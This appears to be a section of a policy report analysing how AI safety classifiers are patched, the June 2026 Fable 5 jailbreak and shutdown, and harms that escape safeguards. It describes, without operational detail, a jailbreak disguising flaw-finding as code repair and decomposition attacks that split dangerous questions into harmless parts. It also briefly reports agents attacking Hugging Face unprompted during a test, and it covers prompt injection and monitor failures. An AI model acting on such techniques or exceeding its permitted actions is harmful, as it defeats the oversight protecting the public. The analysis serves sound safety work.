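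### How a hasty patch does harm

A patch can stop the reported jailbreak and still leave users worse off. Suppose ordinary users send ten million requests a day and the classifier wrongly refuses 0.05% of them. A patch that raises this rate to 0.15% wrongly refuses 10,000 more requests a day.

A patch can also make a classifier miss attacks that it used to block. Suppose a developer keeps 2,000 prompts from past jailbreaks, and the old classifier missed 40 of them. The retrained classifier also misses 40, so both versions block 98% and the patch looks harmless. But if the two sets of 40 don't overlap, the new version lets through 40 attacks that the old one blocked. The developer can see this only by comparing the two versions' results prompt by prompt.

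The third danger is a patch that fits only the reported example. Peng and colleagues also tried having a language model write text patterns to filter out attacks. The patterns worked well against the strategies they were based on, but much less well against altered forms. A patch like this will pass if the developer retests it with only the prompt from the bug report.

Every patch also weakens the evidence gathered before it. Schäbe and Braband treat a repaired component as a new one, so a developer who patches daily, as Clymer and colleagues propose, never has more than a day's operating record for the current version. The thousands of hours of red-teaming were all spent on earlier versions. A claim about such a safeguard therefore has to rest partly on the process for updating it, and regulators in other fields have already had to decide how to approve such processes.

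### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer of medical software include a *predetermined change control plan* in its application. The plan lists the intended changes, such as retraining an image-reading program for new scanners. It also explains how the manufacturer will develop and test each change, and includes an assessment of the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application. Other changes remain subject to the ordinary rules.

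UN Regulation 156, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires carmakers to have an approved system for managing software updates. For each update, the carmaker determines whether it could affect a part of the car that the authorities have approved. If so, it has to go back to the authority. If not, it documents the decision and releases the update. If an over-the-air update fails, the car must be able to restore the previous version or reach a safe state.

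Neither scheme was designed mainly for repairs under attack. For security, IEC refers users of its functional safety standard to IEC 62443, a series on industrial control systems. Under that series, the supplier checks that a security patch closes the flaw without breaking anything else, and delivers it promptly. A plant operator who can't install the patch at once can protect the equipment in another way, for example by disconnecting it from outside networks. An AI developer can similarly send all requests on the affected subject to a weaker model until a tested patch is ready.

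Regulators examine the FDA plan and the carmaker's update system before anyone relies on them. No authority has to approve how an AI developer patches its classifiers, so the developer would write the plan and judge its own compliance. The next edition of Part 1 of IEC 61508 introduces requirements on how independent safety assessors must be. A developer could apply the same principle by having someone outside the classifier team approve the plan and an outside institute check it.

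### A change plan for a classifier

The plan below borrows from all three regimes. Its figures are invented.

| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Add a filter against a reported technique; retrain on that technique and its variants; make the threshold stricter |
| Changes that need fresh approval | Alter the written rules on what to block; loosen the threshold; remove a layer; put a more capable model behind the classifier |
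| Regression set | Every past jailbreak, with variants kept out of training, and 200,000 ordinary requests |
| False-refusal limit | At most 0.10% of ordinary requests, from a starting point of 0.05% |
| Rollback | Return to the previous classifier, but keep the filter against the newest jailbreak |
| Full red-team exercise | After any change that needs fresh approval, after ten patches or six months, or when a patched technique works again |
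| Records | Each report, the times of discovery and repair, the version and the test results |

The filter makes a quick repair reasonably safe. It runs beside the old classifier, and the system blocks a request if either one flags it. Barring a software error, the pair stops everything the old classifier stopped, so adding the filter cannot bring back a jailbreak that was already fixed. The filter does add false refusals, which the developer can measure within hours by replaying ordinary requests. The developer then retrains the classifier at a slower pace, tests it on the full regression set, and removes the filter once the new classifier passes.

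The test for false refusals needs a large sample. If a patch doubles the false refusal rate from 0.05% to 0.10%, 10,000 ordinary requests would produce about five refusals before the patch and ten after. But even if the rate stayed at 0.05%, two separate samples of that size would show an increase of five or more about once in 13 tries. With 200,000 requests per sample, the developer would compare about 100 refusals with 200, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

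The limit must also apply to the total change from a fixed starting point. If each patch only had to stay within 0.005 percentage points of the version before it, ten patches could double the rate even though each one passed. Robustness can drift in the same way, and no quick test will reveal it, so the plan calls for a full exercise after ten patches even if all of them succeeded.

Rolling back a classifier is harder than rolling back a car's software. The car's previous software was usually safe enough the day before, but the classifier's previous version has a known jailbreak, which may be public by now. The developer therefore has to restore it together with the filter or restrict access.

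### The biology update of August 2026

Anthropic's change to Fable 5's biology safeguards is a rare case of a developer publicly describing such a modification. At launch, Anthropic had called its safeguards stricter than ideal and said it aimed to reduce false positives through later updates, but it did not say which changes it would make or how it would test them.

The sequence that Anthropic describes is close to the one in IEC 61508. Anthropic's staff rewrote the rules on what to block and asked experts for comments before they produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked the result. Starting with the rules was right, because changing what a safeguard must block calls for a return to the requirements. Anthropic could spend several weeks on the work because the fault was too many spurious trips, and the old classifier kept blocking dangerous requests in the meantime.

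The published account of the revalidation is much less detailed. Anthropic verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research biology, but gave no rate for missed requests and mentioned no new red-team exercise, though it may have run one. It did report a fall of about 85% in biology requests sent to the weaker model, but that figure doesn't show how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Suppose 10,000 such requests triggered the old classifier and ten of them were harmful. About 1,500 would trigger the new one, whether it caught all ten harmful requests or only five.

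The update also made it more useful for attackers to disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, a tactic Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors use. The old classifier blocked almost all biology, including much ordinary research, so the disguise gained them little. Under the new rules, attackers can try to present a dangerous task as work in any of the benign categories now allowed. Red-team results from the old version are therefore weak evidence of how well the new one resists this tactic. Under the plan above, the update would have needed fresh approval and a full exercise before release.

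Anthropic reports a 60% fall in cyber false positives for Fable 5.1, but this figure combines the effect of a rule change with any gain in accuracy, and the two need different checks. Threat experts have to judge whether the new permission to search for software flaws is wise, while testers can measure whether the classifier applies it correctly. Grading the old and new classifiers on the same requests under each set of rules would separate the two effects.

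## The jailbreak that took Claude Fable 5 offline

In June 2026 Anthropic had to repair a classifier while the model it protected, Claude Fable 5, was offline. Three days after the model's release, the US government had responded to a reported jailbreak with an order that led Anthropic to switch the model off for everyone. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the think tank CNAS, the government had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model. The case is a useful test of the steps described so far because the parties disagreed even about whether the safeguard had failed.

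### From release to return

| Date (Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved defenders |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells the Treasury Secretary that Amazon researchers have jailbroken Fable 5 |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's directive arrives |
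| 12 June, 9:59 p.m. | Fable 5 stops answering |
| 26 June | Commerce lets a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) attributes the 90-minute deadline to an Anthropic source, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the directive. Willison (2026) independently documented the cut-off in a post on his software blog, also titled *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, by publishing the log of a script that had queried the model about once a minute.

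The directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. It did not order a worldwide shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

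### What the government, Amazon and Anthropic said

In the most official statement of the government's concern, Lutnick's letter said officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to an account in Dawn of a copy seen by Reuters. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

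David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave a fuller account on social media, reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused when officials asked him to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Anthropic's side says the 1 p.m. call came with no explanation of the threat. Axios also reports that officials had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company to pull the model, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden warning.

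The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, after Anthropic gave more organisations access to Mythos. The administration had also fallen out with Anthropic over military use of its models, though Sacks denies any connection. If officials already wanted controls, the order is poor evidence of how severe they thought the jailbreak was.

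In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed there had been no interagency review and said the rules did not require one. In June, four members of Congress had asked for the technical evaluations and red-team reports in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same ability, and the severity of the jailbreak depends on the answer.

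Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. Herrera and Nolan report that its researchers promptly told Anthropic about the finding, before Jassy raised the matter in Washington. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason to play the finding down.

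Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, to read Amazon's report. She calls herself the only outside expert to have read it (Techzine, *Fix this code*), and says in an Atlantic article that Anthropic is not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to her account in Kahn (2026), *‘Fix this code’*, Fable 5 refused to review deliberately flawed code for security problems but did repair it, which required finding the flaws. The researchers then turned the output into test scripts by hand. Moussouris thinks the model was doing what defenders need it to do.

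### Anthropic's tests and the new classifier

Anthropic reports that several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5. In the one case where Fable 5 had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, all eight other models that Anthropic tried, the smallest of which was Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration.

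Readers have to trust Anthropic on these results, because the company did not publish its prompts, the number of attempts or the models' answers. About 100 security professionals said in an open letter that other models can review code in a similar way. That supports the general point, but Moussouris was probably the only signatory who had read Amazon's report.

A more important gap is that the comparison couldn't show whether the technique unlocked only easy flaw finding or everything Fable 5 can do. In its June statement, Anthropic described the flaws as minor and previously known. Good models tend to find such flaws, so the result would likely be the same in either case. A better test would apply the technique to code with flaws that Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 cannot, then count how many Fable 5 reports. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but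 it doesn't describe a test of this kind.

Anthropic trained a new classifier during the suspension and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. This is weaker evidence that the classifier blocks altered forms of the technique, for which Anthropic gives no figure. The company acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article, mentions users who found coding tasks more restricted after the model returned.

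When the new classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says can find the same flaws. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards also block it, an attacker who repeats the reported technique on the same code gets much the same help as before. The new classifier is therefore worth its extra false refusals only if the technique could also have been used to find harder flaws, which Anthropic's published comparison does not rule out.

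Anthropic also says that researchers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, examined the old and new safeguards and agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". That verdict is consistent with the department's decision to lift the controls but is harder to reconcile with its decision to impose them, since it covers the safeguards in place on 12 June. CAISI may have tested the safeguards only after the controls were imposed, or the department may have been worried about something other than the strength of the classifiers.

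### Failure, margin or intended answer

The classifier scope that Anthropic published in July gives three different answers, depending on which part of Amazon's finding a reviewer looks at.

| What Fable 5 did | Category in the July scope | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired flawed code | Benign, if the flaws are simple or already identified | Intended answer, no demand on the safety function |
| Identified flaws that weaker models also find | Low-risk dual use, which the safety margin partly blocks | Minor jailbreak |
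| Wrote code showing how to exploit one flaw | Exploit development, high-risk dual use | Dangerous failure by category |

Moussouris's reading matches the top row, but it doesn't fully account for the evidence. Fable 5 had refused a direct request to review the same code, so the safeguard was evidently set to block that help, and the researchers got it anyway. Anthropic's classification, an intrusion into the safety margin, therefore describes most of the finding better than either "no jailbreak" or a breach of the barrier around Mythos.

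The bottom row is harder to settle because the accounts differ. Anthropic says the model produced the demonstration, while Moussouris describes scripts that people made from the model's output. They may be describing different things. If the model wrote the exploit code, it got past a safeguard that Anthropic says blocks such code, even if the code was of little use to an attacker.

Anthropic also published this scope after it knew where Amazon's finding would fall. The boundaries may still be right, and some of them plainly count against the company. But a reviewer would want the version in force on 9 June, just as an accident investigator asks for the trip setting on the day of the accident.

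### What each measure would have said

Fable 5 would not have met SIL 1 if judged by its failure rate. It had been public for less than three days when Jassy called the Treasury Secretary, and one dangerous failure in 72 hours is about 1,400 times the maximum hourly rate for SIL 1. Every model that AISI's red team has attacked would also fail a standard that allowed no jailbreaks. Anthropic made this point on 12 June, arguing that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

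An attack-potential rating would have looked nearly as bad. Amazon's researchers needed at most a few days (1 point) and used public knowledge and ordinary equipment (no points). Even if an evaluator rated them as experts (6 points), the total would be 7. That falls in the Basic band, so the safeguard would fall short of the lowest level in the Common Criteria if the evaluator accepted the finding as a breach of the requirement.

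By contrast, if eight other models give the same help, the estimated uplift from this finding is close to zero, and the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale would put it in its lowest band, CJS-0. But that result depends on the choice of baseline. Anthropic used the models on sale in June 2026 as the baseline for Fable 5's cyber abilities, whereas it uses a fixed 2023 baseline for biological weapons.

The result of the unperformed test would also affect the jailbreak's score. If the technique could make Fable 5 reveal flaws that no other model finds, its capability gain would be large. It would also score high on the remaining axes, because it is simple to use and newspapers have described it, so it could land near the top of the scale. When Lutnick signed the letter, nobody had publicly shown whether the technique could reveal such flaws.

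### Was withdrawal proportionate?

A temporary stop had some justification while the facts were unsettled. Anthropic had called the underlying model too dangerous for general release without safeguards. Officials had heard from several companies, and Anthropic did not want to pause.

The decision also has to account for the cost of a stop. Suppose, with invented figures, that leaving the technique open would cause an average of $50 million of damage a day if it reached Mythos-level flaws and none if it did not. Withdrawing the model would cost users $20 million a day, and sending all coding requests to a weaker model would cost $8 million. At a 20% chance that the technique reaches such flaws, the expected damage is $10 million a day, which justifies rerouting but not withdrawal. An official who put the damage at $500 million a day could justify withdrawal at a chance of only 4%, but would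 still prefer rerouting if it blocked the technique equally well.

Rerouting only security questions would not have worked, because the technique made the job look like ordinary code repair. Anthropic would have had to move all coding, probably the most valuable use of the product, to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 would still have been available to everyone else.

Withdrawal was also a poor safe state. The error message in Willison's log told users to switch to Opus 4.8, which finds the flaws in Amazon's report just as well if Anthropic's tests are right. Mythos 5 went offline too, so its approved defenders lost access for two weeks or more, while attackers could still use other models capable of what Amazon had demonstrated. CNAS recommends graded responses, from patching a jailbreak, to checking users' identities, to cutting off public access. In June the government had no such procedure, and Anthropic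 had no identity check for the middle step.

### Who grades a jailbreak

Officials and Anthropic could not agree on the jailbreak's severity partly because no one they both trusted had graded it. Anthropic wrote the scope, graded the finding, ran the tests on rival models, and chose the outside reader of Amazon's report. Its low grade may well be correct, but it also had a strong financial interest in a low grade because it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

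On 30 June, the day before the model came back, Anthropic promised to notify the government of "significant" jailbreaks. The company decides which jailbreaks are significant, so giving one a low grade also removes the duty to report it. One remedy would be to report every jailbreak that meets a fixed factual test, such as producing working exploit code, before anyone grades it.

Government graders may not be independent. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a standing process that reproduces each reported jailbreak, tests it on models across the industry and rates its severity. This process would have answered the question from Congress about other models. But CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls, and the NSA had reportedly been lobbying for them. Kahn reports that Axios quoted an official who objected that the administration regarded Moussouris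 as a "radical Democrat", which suggests that a reviewer's politics could count for more than the technical argument. IEC 61508 sets a minimum degree of independence for functional safety assessors, and here the assessor would need to be independent of both the developer and the officials who can order a recall.

The response only loosely followed the severity of the jailbreaks. According to CNAS, Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's model card that AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. As described, that jailbreak was broader than Amazon's technique. Anthropic maintained on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, so it must have judged that AISI's was not universal. The government knew of the planned release and did not object, according to a source close to the company.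 Amazon's simpler technique led to the shutdown three days after launch.

Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not share new models before release under the president's voluntary framework. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes a government-mandated preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July. Early government testing may catch serious jailbreaks before the public can use them, but the threat of a recall could make companies slower to tell each other or the government about jailbreaks they find.

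## What the safeguard framing leaves out

The argument over Fable 5 was about whether Amazon's researchers had bypassed a safeguard. People can also do harm with AI models when every safeguard works as specified, or when the model has no safeguards. Sometimes AI models cause harm without a malicious user.

### Harmless requests that add up to harm

In January 2025 a man set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel, causing one death and seven injuries. He had asked ChatGPT about things like the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but not how to build a bomb, as Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. A classifier that checks such messages one at a time is unlikely to block any of them.

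Brown and colleagues measured how much help an attacker can get this way. They had a language model write multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and kept 50 that well-guarded models refuse and weak models usually get wrong. When they asked GPT-5 these questions directly, it refused nearly all and got 1.3% right. They then had a small open model, which did little better than guessing on its own, break each question into harmless-looking parts, send these to GPT-5 and combine the replies. This raised the score to 50.6%, compared with 18.7% for the best ordinary jailbreak.

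The 50.6% somewhat overstates the help, because guessing also gets some multiple-choice questions right. The answers counted as correct were those on which several strong models agreed. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused less, splitting the questions worked no better than an ordinary jailbreak (65.6% versus 67.3%). Attackers therefore seem to gain most from this method against the models that refuse most reliably.

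The method helps an attacker less with fraud. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) tested 14 models with twelve-prompt sequences about romance scams, executive impersonation and identity theft. Prompts with an innocent pretext drew more help than openly criminal prompts or simple jailbreaks. Even so, 88.5% of all answers were refusals or generic information, and only 5.6% contained material that a criminal could use immediately. The prompts were fixed in advance, so a fraudster who adapts to the answers would probably get more help.

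A developer can include split-up requests in the framing by treating the attacker's whole campaign as the demand. Clymer and colleagues already let their red-teamers split requests, so attacks that succeed this way count against the safeguards. But the safeguard then has to assess messages together. Even the exact guard whose conditions Amer and colleagues worked out would not be enough, because it judges each text separately, and their analysis leaves out attacks that combine several permitted texts.

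Brown and colleagues propose a *stateful* defence, which keeps a record of each user's queries and blocks the user when the queries together amount to misuse. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 versions of a related safeguard, a monitor that reads the transcript of an AI agent at work. Monitors that judged the agent's actions rated a split-up attack as more suspicious than a harmless task about 95% of the time. But all 17 were poor at raising the alarm after the agent had begun to do harm and before it had finished. A late alarm can still lead to a ban, but it can't undo a data theft. A language model wrote the agents' side of these transcripts, so real attacks may be harder to recognise.

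Attackers can also spread their questions over several accounts. Identity checks make that harder, but they don't help if the attacker uses several companies' models, because no single developer sees the whole campaign.

### Help that nobody wants to refuse

Some help that enables misuse looks innocent even to a monitor that reads the whole transcript. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give the example of phishing emails, which are ordinary emails asking the reader to click a link or open an attachment. The malicious content is in the linked page or attached file, which is not part of the model's input, so a model could refuse to write every phishing email only by refusing to write emails at all. They make a similar argument about biological weapons, because most of the questions a terrorist would ask are about synthetic biology in general.

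McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) conclude in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that safety depends on where and how someone uses a model. They note that traditional safety engineering already takes this approach, for example by assessing a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather.

The objection would stand even if nobody could jailbreak any model. Suppose, in the invented example from the safety case, that an attacker who asks only permitted questions succeeds with probability *t*/8000 after *t* days, instead of *t*/10000 without AI. The average chance of success rises from 0.75% to 0.94%. That adds $3.75 million of damage a year, even though every safeguard has worked as specified, and a red team that looks for forbidden answers won't find it.

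Whether a model refuses can depend heavily on what a request reveals. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese company's model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. It refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits without saying what they were for, although either a defender or an attacker could have set them.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket rules for either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions themselves. They want models to refuse to produce sexual images of children, because such images are harmful whoever asks for them. They first made another exception for intimate images created without consent, but withdrew it because a model can't tell whether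 the person shown consented. They still think it reasonable for a developer to make its model refuse all nude images, since users lose much less than they would if it refused all emails. Their objection therefore depends partly on how much users lose from false refusals.

Their biology example is also dated. They argued that information about pathogens was easy to find and that the laboratory work was the hard part. Zhang and colleagues have since found that AI models gave novices a fourfold gain in accuracy on computer-based biology tasks, compared with the internet alone. Refusing the most specific questions may therefore prevent some harm, even if models still answer the general ones.

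Narayanan and Kapoor recommend defences at the point of attack, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They also think detecting misuse afterwards is much easier than refusing it at the time. An analyst can look at hundreds of queries from one account, and sometimes at the finished attack, whereas a classifier has to judge each query as it arrives. Detection only works if the developer runs the model and can see what users do with it.

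### Models the developer does not control

An attacker refused by one company can try another. FAR.AI's prices for a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* predicts that attackers will keep trying models until they give up, attract attention or find one they can jailbreak. Public safety then depends largely on the weakest models they can reach.

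In the invented example, attackers do $15 million of damage a year without AI and $50 million with an assistant that has no safeguards. Suppose another developer offers a slightly weaker model, also without safeguards, that would let them do $44 million. If the assistant's developer then adds perfect safeguards, attackers switch to the other model, and the total damage falls by only 12% even though all misuse of the assistant has stopped. If the other model catches up with the assistant, the safeguards prevent no damage.

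An *open-weight* model is the hardest case, because anyone can download its parameters (the weights) and run it privately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer then permanently loses the ability to monitor or ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Users can also often reverse refusal training easily. Mai and colleagues tested 14 models, including two open ones retrained to remove their safeguards. These two gave ready-to-use criminal material in 22.5% of answers, four times the rate for all 14 together.

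A perfect safeguard on a closed model therefore keeps the model's abilities from attackers only until open models catch up. AISI and CAISI both measured how far GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, lags behind. The research institute Epoch AI tracks the lag on a general index of ability, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by its researcher Barry, does the same for hacking skills. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open models take to match closed models' earlier scores.

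| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on long attacks against simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 in cyber | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 overall | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models in general ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 in cyber | 6–7 months |
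| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo, on 3 December 2026 | 93 and 177 days |

The tests differ, so small differences between rows mean little, but every estimate is well under a year. In AISI's internal tests, the cyber lag had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The lag may grow again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests a lag of up to nine months for Chinese models, many of them open, because of tighter controls on chips and on copying from American models. AISI warns that its figures don't predict when open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

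Attackers may not mind using an older model if it is cheap. AISI paid about $85 for a long simulated attack with the closed models that GLM-5.2 roughly matched, and estimates that the same attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2.

Some open-weight developers delay releasing their models' weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August to test and strengthen its safety controls. The delay gives defenders a little more time, but users can remove many of the controls once they have the weights.

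Theft has a similar effect on a closed model. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company gave researchers access. A thief with the weights doesn't have to get past classifiers or worry about account bans. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, theft falls under the claim that the safeguards stay in place, which therefore depends on the company's security.

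A model's safeguards are still useful when rival models have weak ones. If two equally capable models both lack safeguards, protecting only one achieves little, but the total damage can't fall until somebody protects one of them. Some attackers blocked by one model will also give up or get caught while looking for another. During the months when a closed model has abilities that no other model has, its safeguards are the main protection against misuse of those abilities.

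### Agents without a malicious user

A model can refuse only if someone makes a harmful request. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had asked them to or jailbroken them. Even a perfect refusal system would have had no request to refuse. A safety case for misuse would not have covered the attack either, because it deals with what customers do with a model after release.

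Outsiders can also turn an agent against an innocent user through *prompt injection*, by hiding an instruction in an email or web page that the agent reads. Pramod and colleagues found that monitors that checked for harmful content were barely better than chance at detecting these attacks, while those that checked the agent's actions scored an attack as more suspicious than a harmless run about 99% of the time.

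A developer can therefore keep the idea of a safety function for agents by defining the demand as a dangerous action instead of a harmful request. The specification would then list actions, such as connecting to a computer outside the test environment. This safety function is different from refusal and needs its own evidence. The test by Pramod and colleagues provides only some of that evidence. In every attack the harmful goal came from a person, so the test shows little about an agent that finds its own way around a restriction.

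### The dangerous ability itself

Engineers try to redesign a dangerous pressure vessel before they add a safety valve. Treating the unsafeguarded model as the equipment under control skips this step, because the analysis then takes the dangerous ability as given and covers only how well the developer guards it. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, argues that mitigating a risk by definition means accepting that some of it will remain. The evidence may instead be a reason for the developer to reconsider using the model.

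The step matters more as models improve. In the invented example, the unsafeguarded assistant adds $35 million of damage a year and the developer tolerates $10 million, so the safeguards must remove 71% of the uplift. They must remove 97% if a later model adds $350 million, and 99.7% if it adds $3.5 billion. Anthropic forecast that a public universal jailbreak might be available one day in ten. If attackers got the full uplift on those days, safeguards that worked perfectly on all other days would remove about 90%. That is enough for the first model but not for the later ones, so for those the developer would have to make the model itself less dangerous or keep it from the public.

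Developers have two main ways to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. *Data filtering* excludes documents on the hazardous subject from the training data. *Unlearning* trains a finished model further until it can no longer answer questions on the subject. Refusal training only teaches the model to withhold what it knows, so anyone who reverses it gets the knowledge back. Bernardi and colleagues described unlearning in 2024 as harder to undo than the safeguards that small teams can cheaply remove. That would make removing knowledge most valuable for open models, because CAISI warned in 2026 that their users can bypass any safeguard by running the model themselves.

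The claim that removal is harder to undo still needs testing. A developer who relies on removal should give testers the weights and let them try to train the knowledge back in, just as a developer who relies on classifiers lets a red team attack them.

Even after a successful removal, a model can still use knowledge that an attacker supplies. The small model in the test by Brown and colleagues could not answer the biology questions by itself, but it often assembled the right answer once GPT-5 had supplied the pieces. A model with filtered training data might do the same with pieces from a library or another model. Removal therefore protects best against attackers who have no other good source of the knowledge.

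Removing knowledge from a model also hinders legitimate users more than adding a classifier does. Bernardi and colleagues note that taking virology out of a model may hinder students as well as scientists trying to combat diseases. A developer can give a verified scientist a more permissive classifier, but can't provide access to knowledge the model never learned. Cyber abilities are even harder to remove, because finding flaws in software draws on the same understanding of code that makes a model useful to programmers.

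The framing allows a decision not to release a model, because the developer in the safety case has to stay below a risk threshold. But a threshold doesn't settle whether the developer needed to create the ability. A reviewer could ask for a written explanation of why removing the ability or building a less capable model would not be enough, and what benefit would be lost. Withholding a finished model only partly substitutes for not creating the ability, because someone can still steal the model and agents can still do harm during tests.

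### Attackers and society's defences

A jailbreak causes harm only when someone acts on what the model provides. Bernardi and colleagues therefore distinguish measures that change what AI can do, or who has access to it, from *adaptation*, which reduces the harm from abilities that people already have. They divide adaptation into three kinds, each changing a different quantity in the uplift model. Their examples involve a criminal who uses AI to write targeted phishing emails and steal company secrets.

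| Kind of measure | Example | Quantity it changes |
|---|---|---|
| *Avoidance* makes harmful use harder or more costly | Keep staff contact details private; punish offenders | Number of attempts, *a*, and the time attackers will spend, *f*(*t*) |
| *Defence* stops harmful use from succeeding | Train staff; warn them of suspicious emails | Chances of success, *p* |
| *Remedy* limits the damage after a success | Store some false documents among the real ones | Damage per success, *D* |

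Adaptation can prevent more damage than better safeguards. In the invented example, attackers do $20 million of damage a year with the safeguarded assistant and would do $15 million without it. Perfect safeguards would therefore prevent at most $5 million. If hospitals and companies halved the damage from each successful attack, for example with backup systems, they would prevent $10 million. Their backups would also work against attackers who used an open model, a stolen one or none at all.

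The savings would also make the developer's safety case easier to pass. Halving the damage per success cuts the assistant's uplift from $5 million to $2.5 million, so the developer could weaken its safeguards and stay under the same threshold. Hospitals would have paid for an improvement that the weaker safeguards could cancel out. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should morally bear some of the cost of harmful uses because they profit from the beneficial ones, but see no legal way to make them do so. A regulator could at least prevent weaker safeguards by requiring the developer to calculate uplift with society's defences as they stood on a fixed date.

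Adaptation is often slow. Bernardi and colleagues mention that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, while open models follow closed ones within months. Cyber defenders have the advantage of being able to use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get comparable ones. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Adaptation and safeguards on closed models therefore depend on each other, because the safeguards provide time that defenders have to use.

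### What an uplift model can absorb

Supporters of the framing can reply that it was meant to describe only one barrier. AISI presents safeguards as one way to manage misuse risk, alongside showing that a model lacks the dangerous ability and making society more resilient. The uplift model can also account for several of the omissions, but not all of them.

| Omission | Where it enters the safety case | What stays outside |
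|---|---|---|
| Split-up requests | Evasion time, *E*(*r*), if red-teamers may split requests | Campaigns spread over several companies |
| Permitted dual-use help | Nowhere, because only answers to harmful requests move an attacker forward | All of it, unless the developer adds a success curve for attackers who ask only permitted questions |
| Other companies' models and open models | The chance of success without the assistant, *p*ₙₒₙₑ | The total damage from all models |
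| Stolen weights | The claim that the safeguards stay in place | The damage if that claim is false |
| Agents without a malicious user | Nowhere, because the model starts from the number of attackers | All of it |
| The decision to build the ability | The threshold, which can block a release | Whether a safer design would have given the same benefits |
| Attackers' numbers and intent | *a* and *f*(*t*) | Attackers whom the assistant itself attracts |
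| Society's defences | *p* and *D* | Who pays for them |

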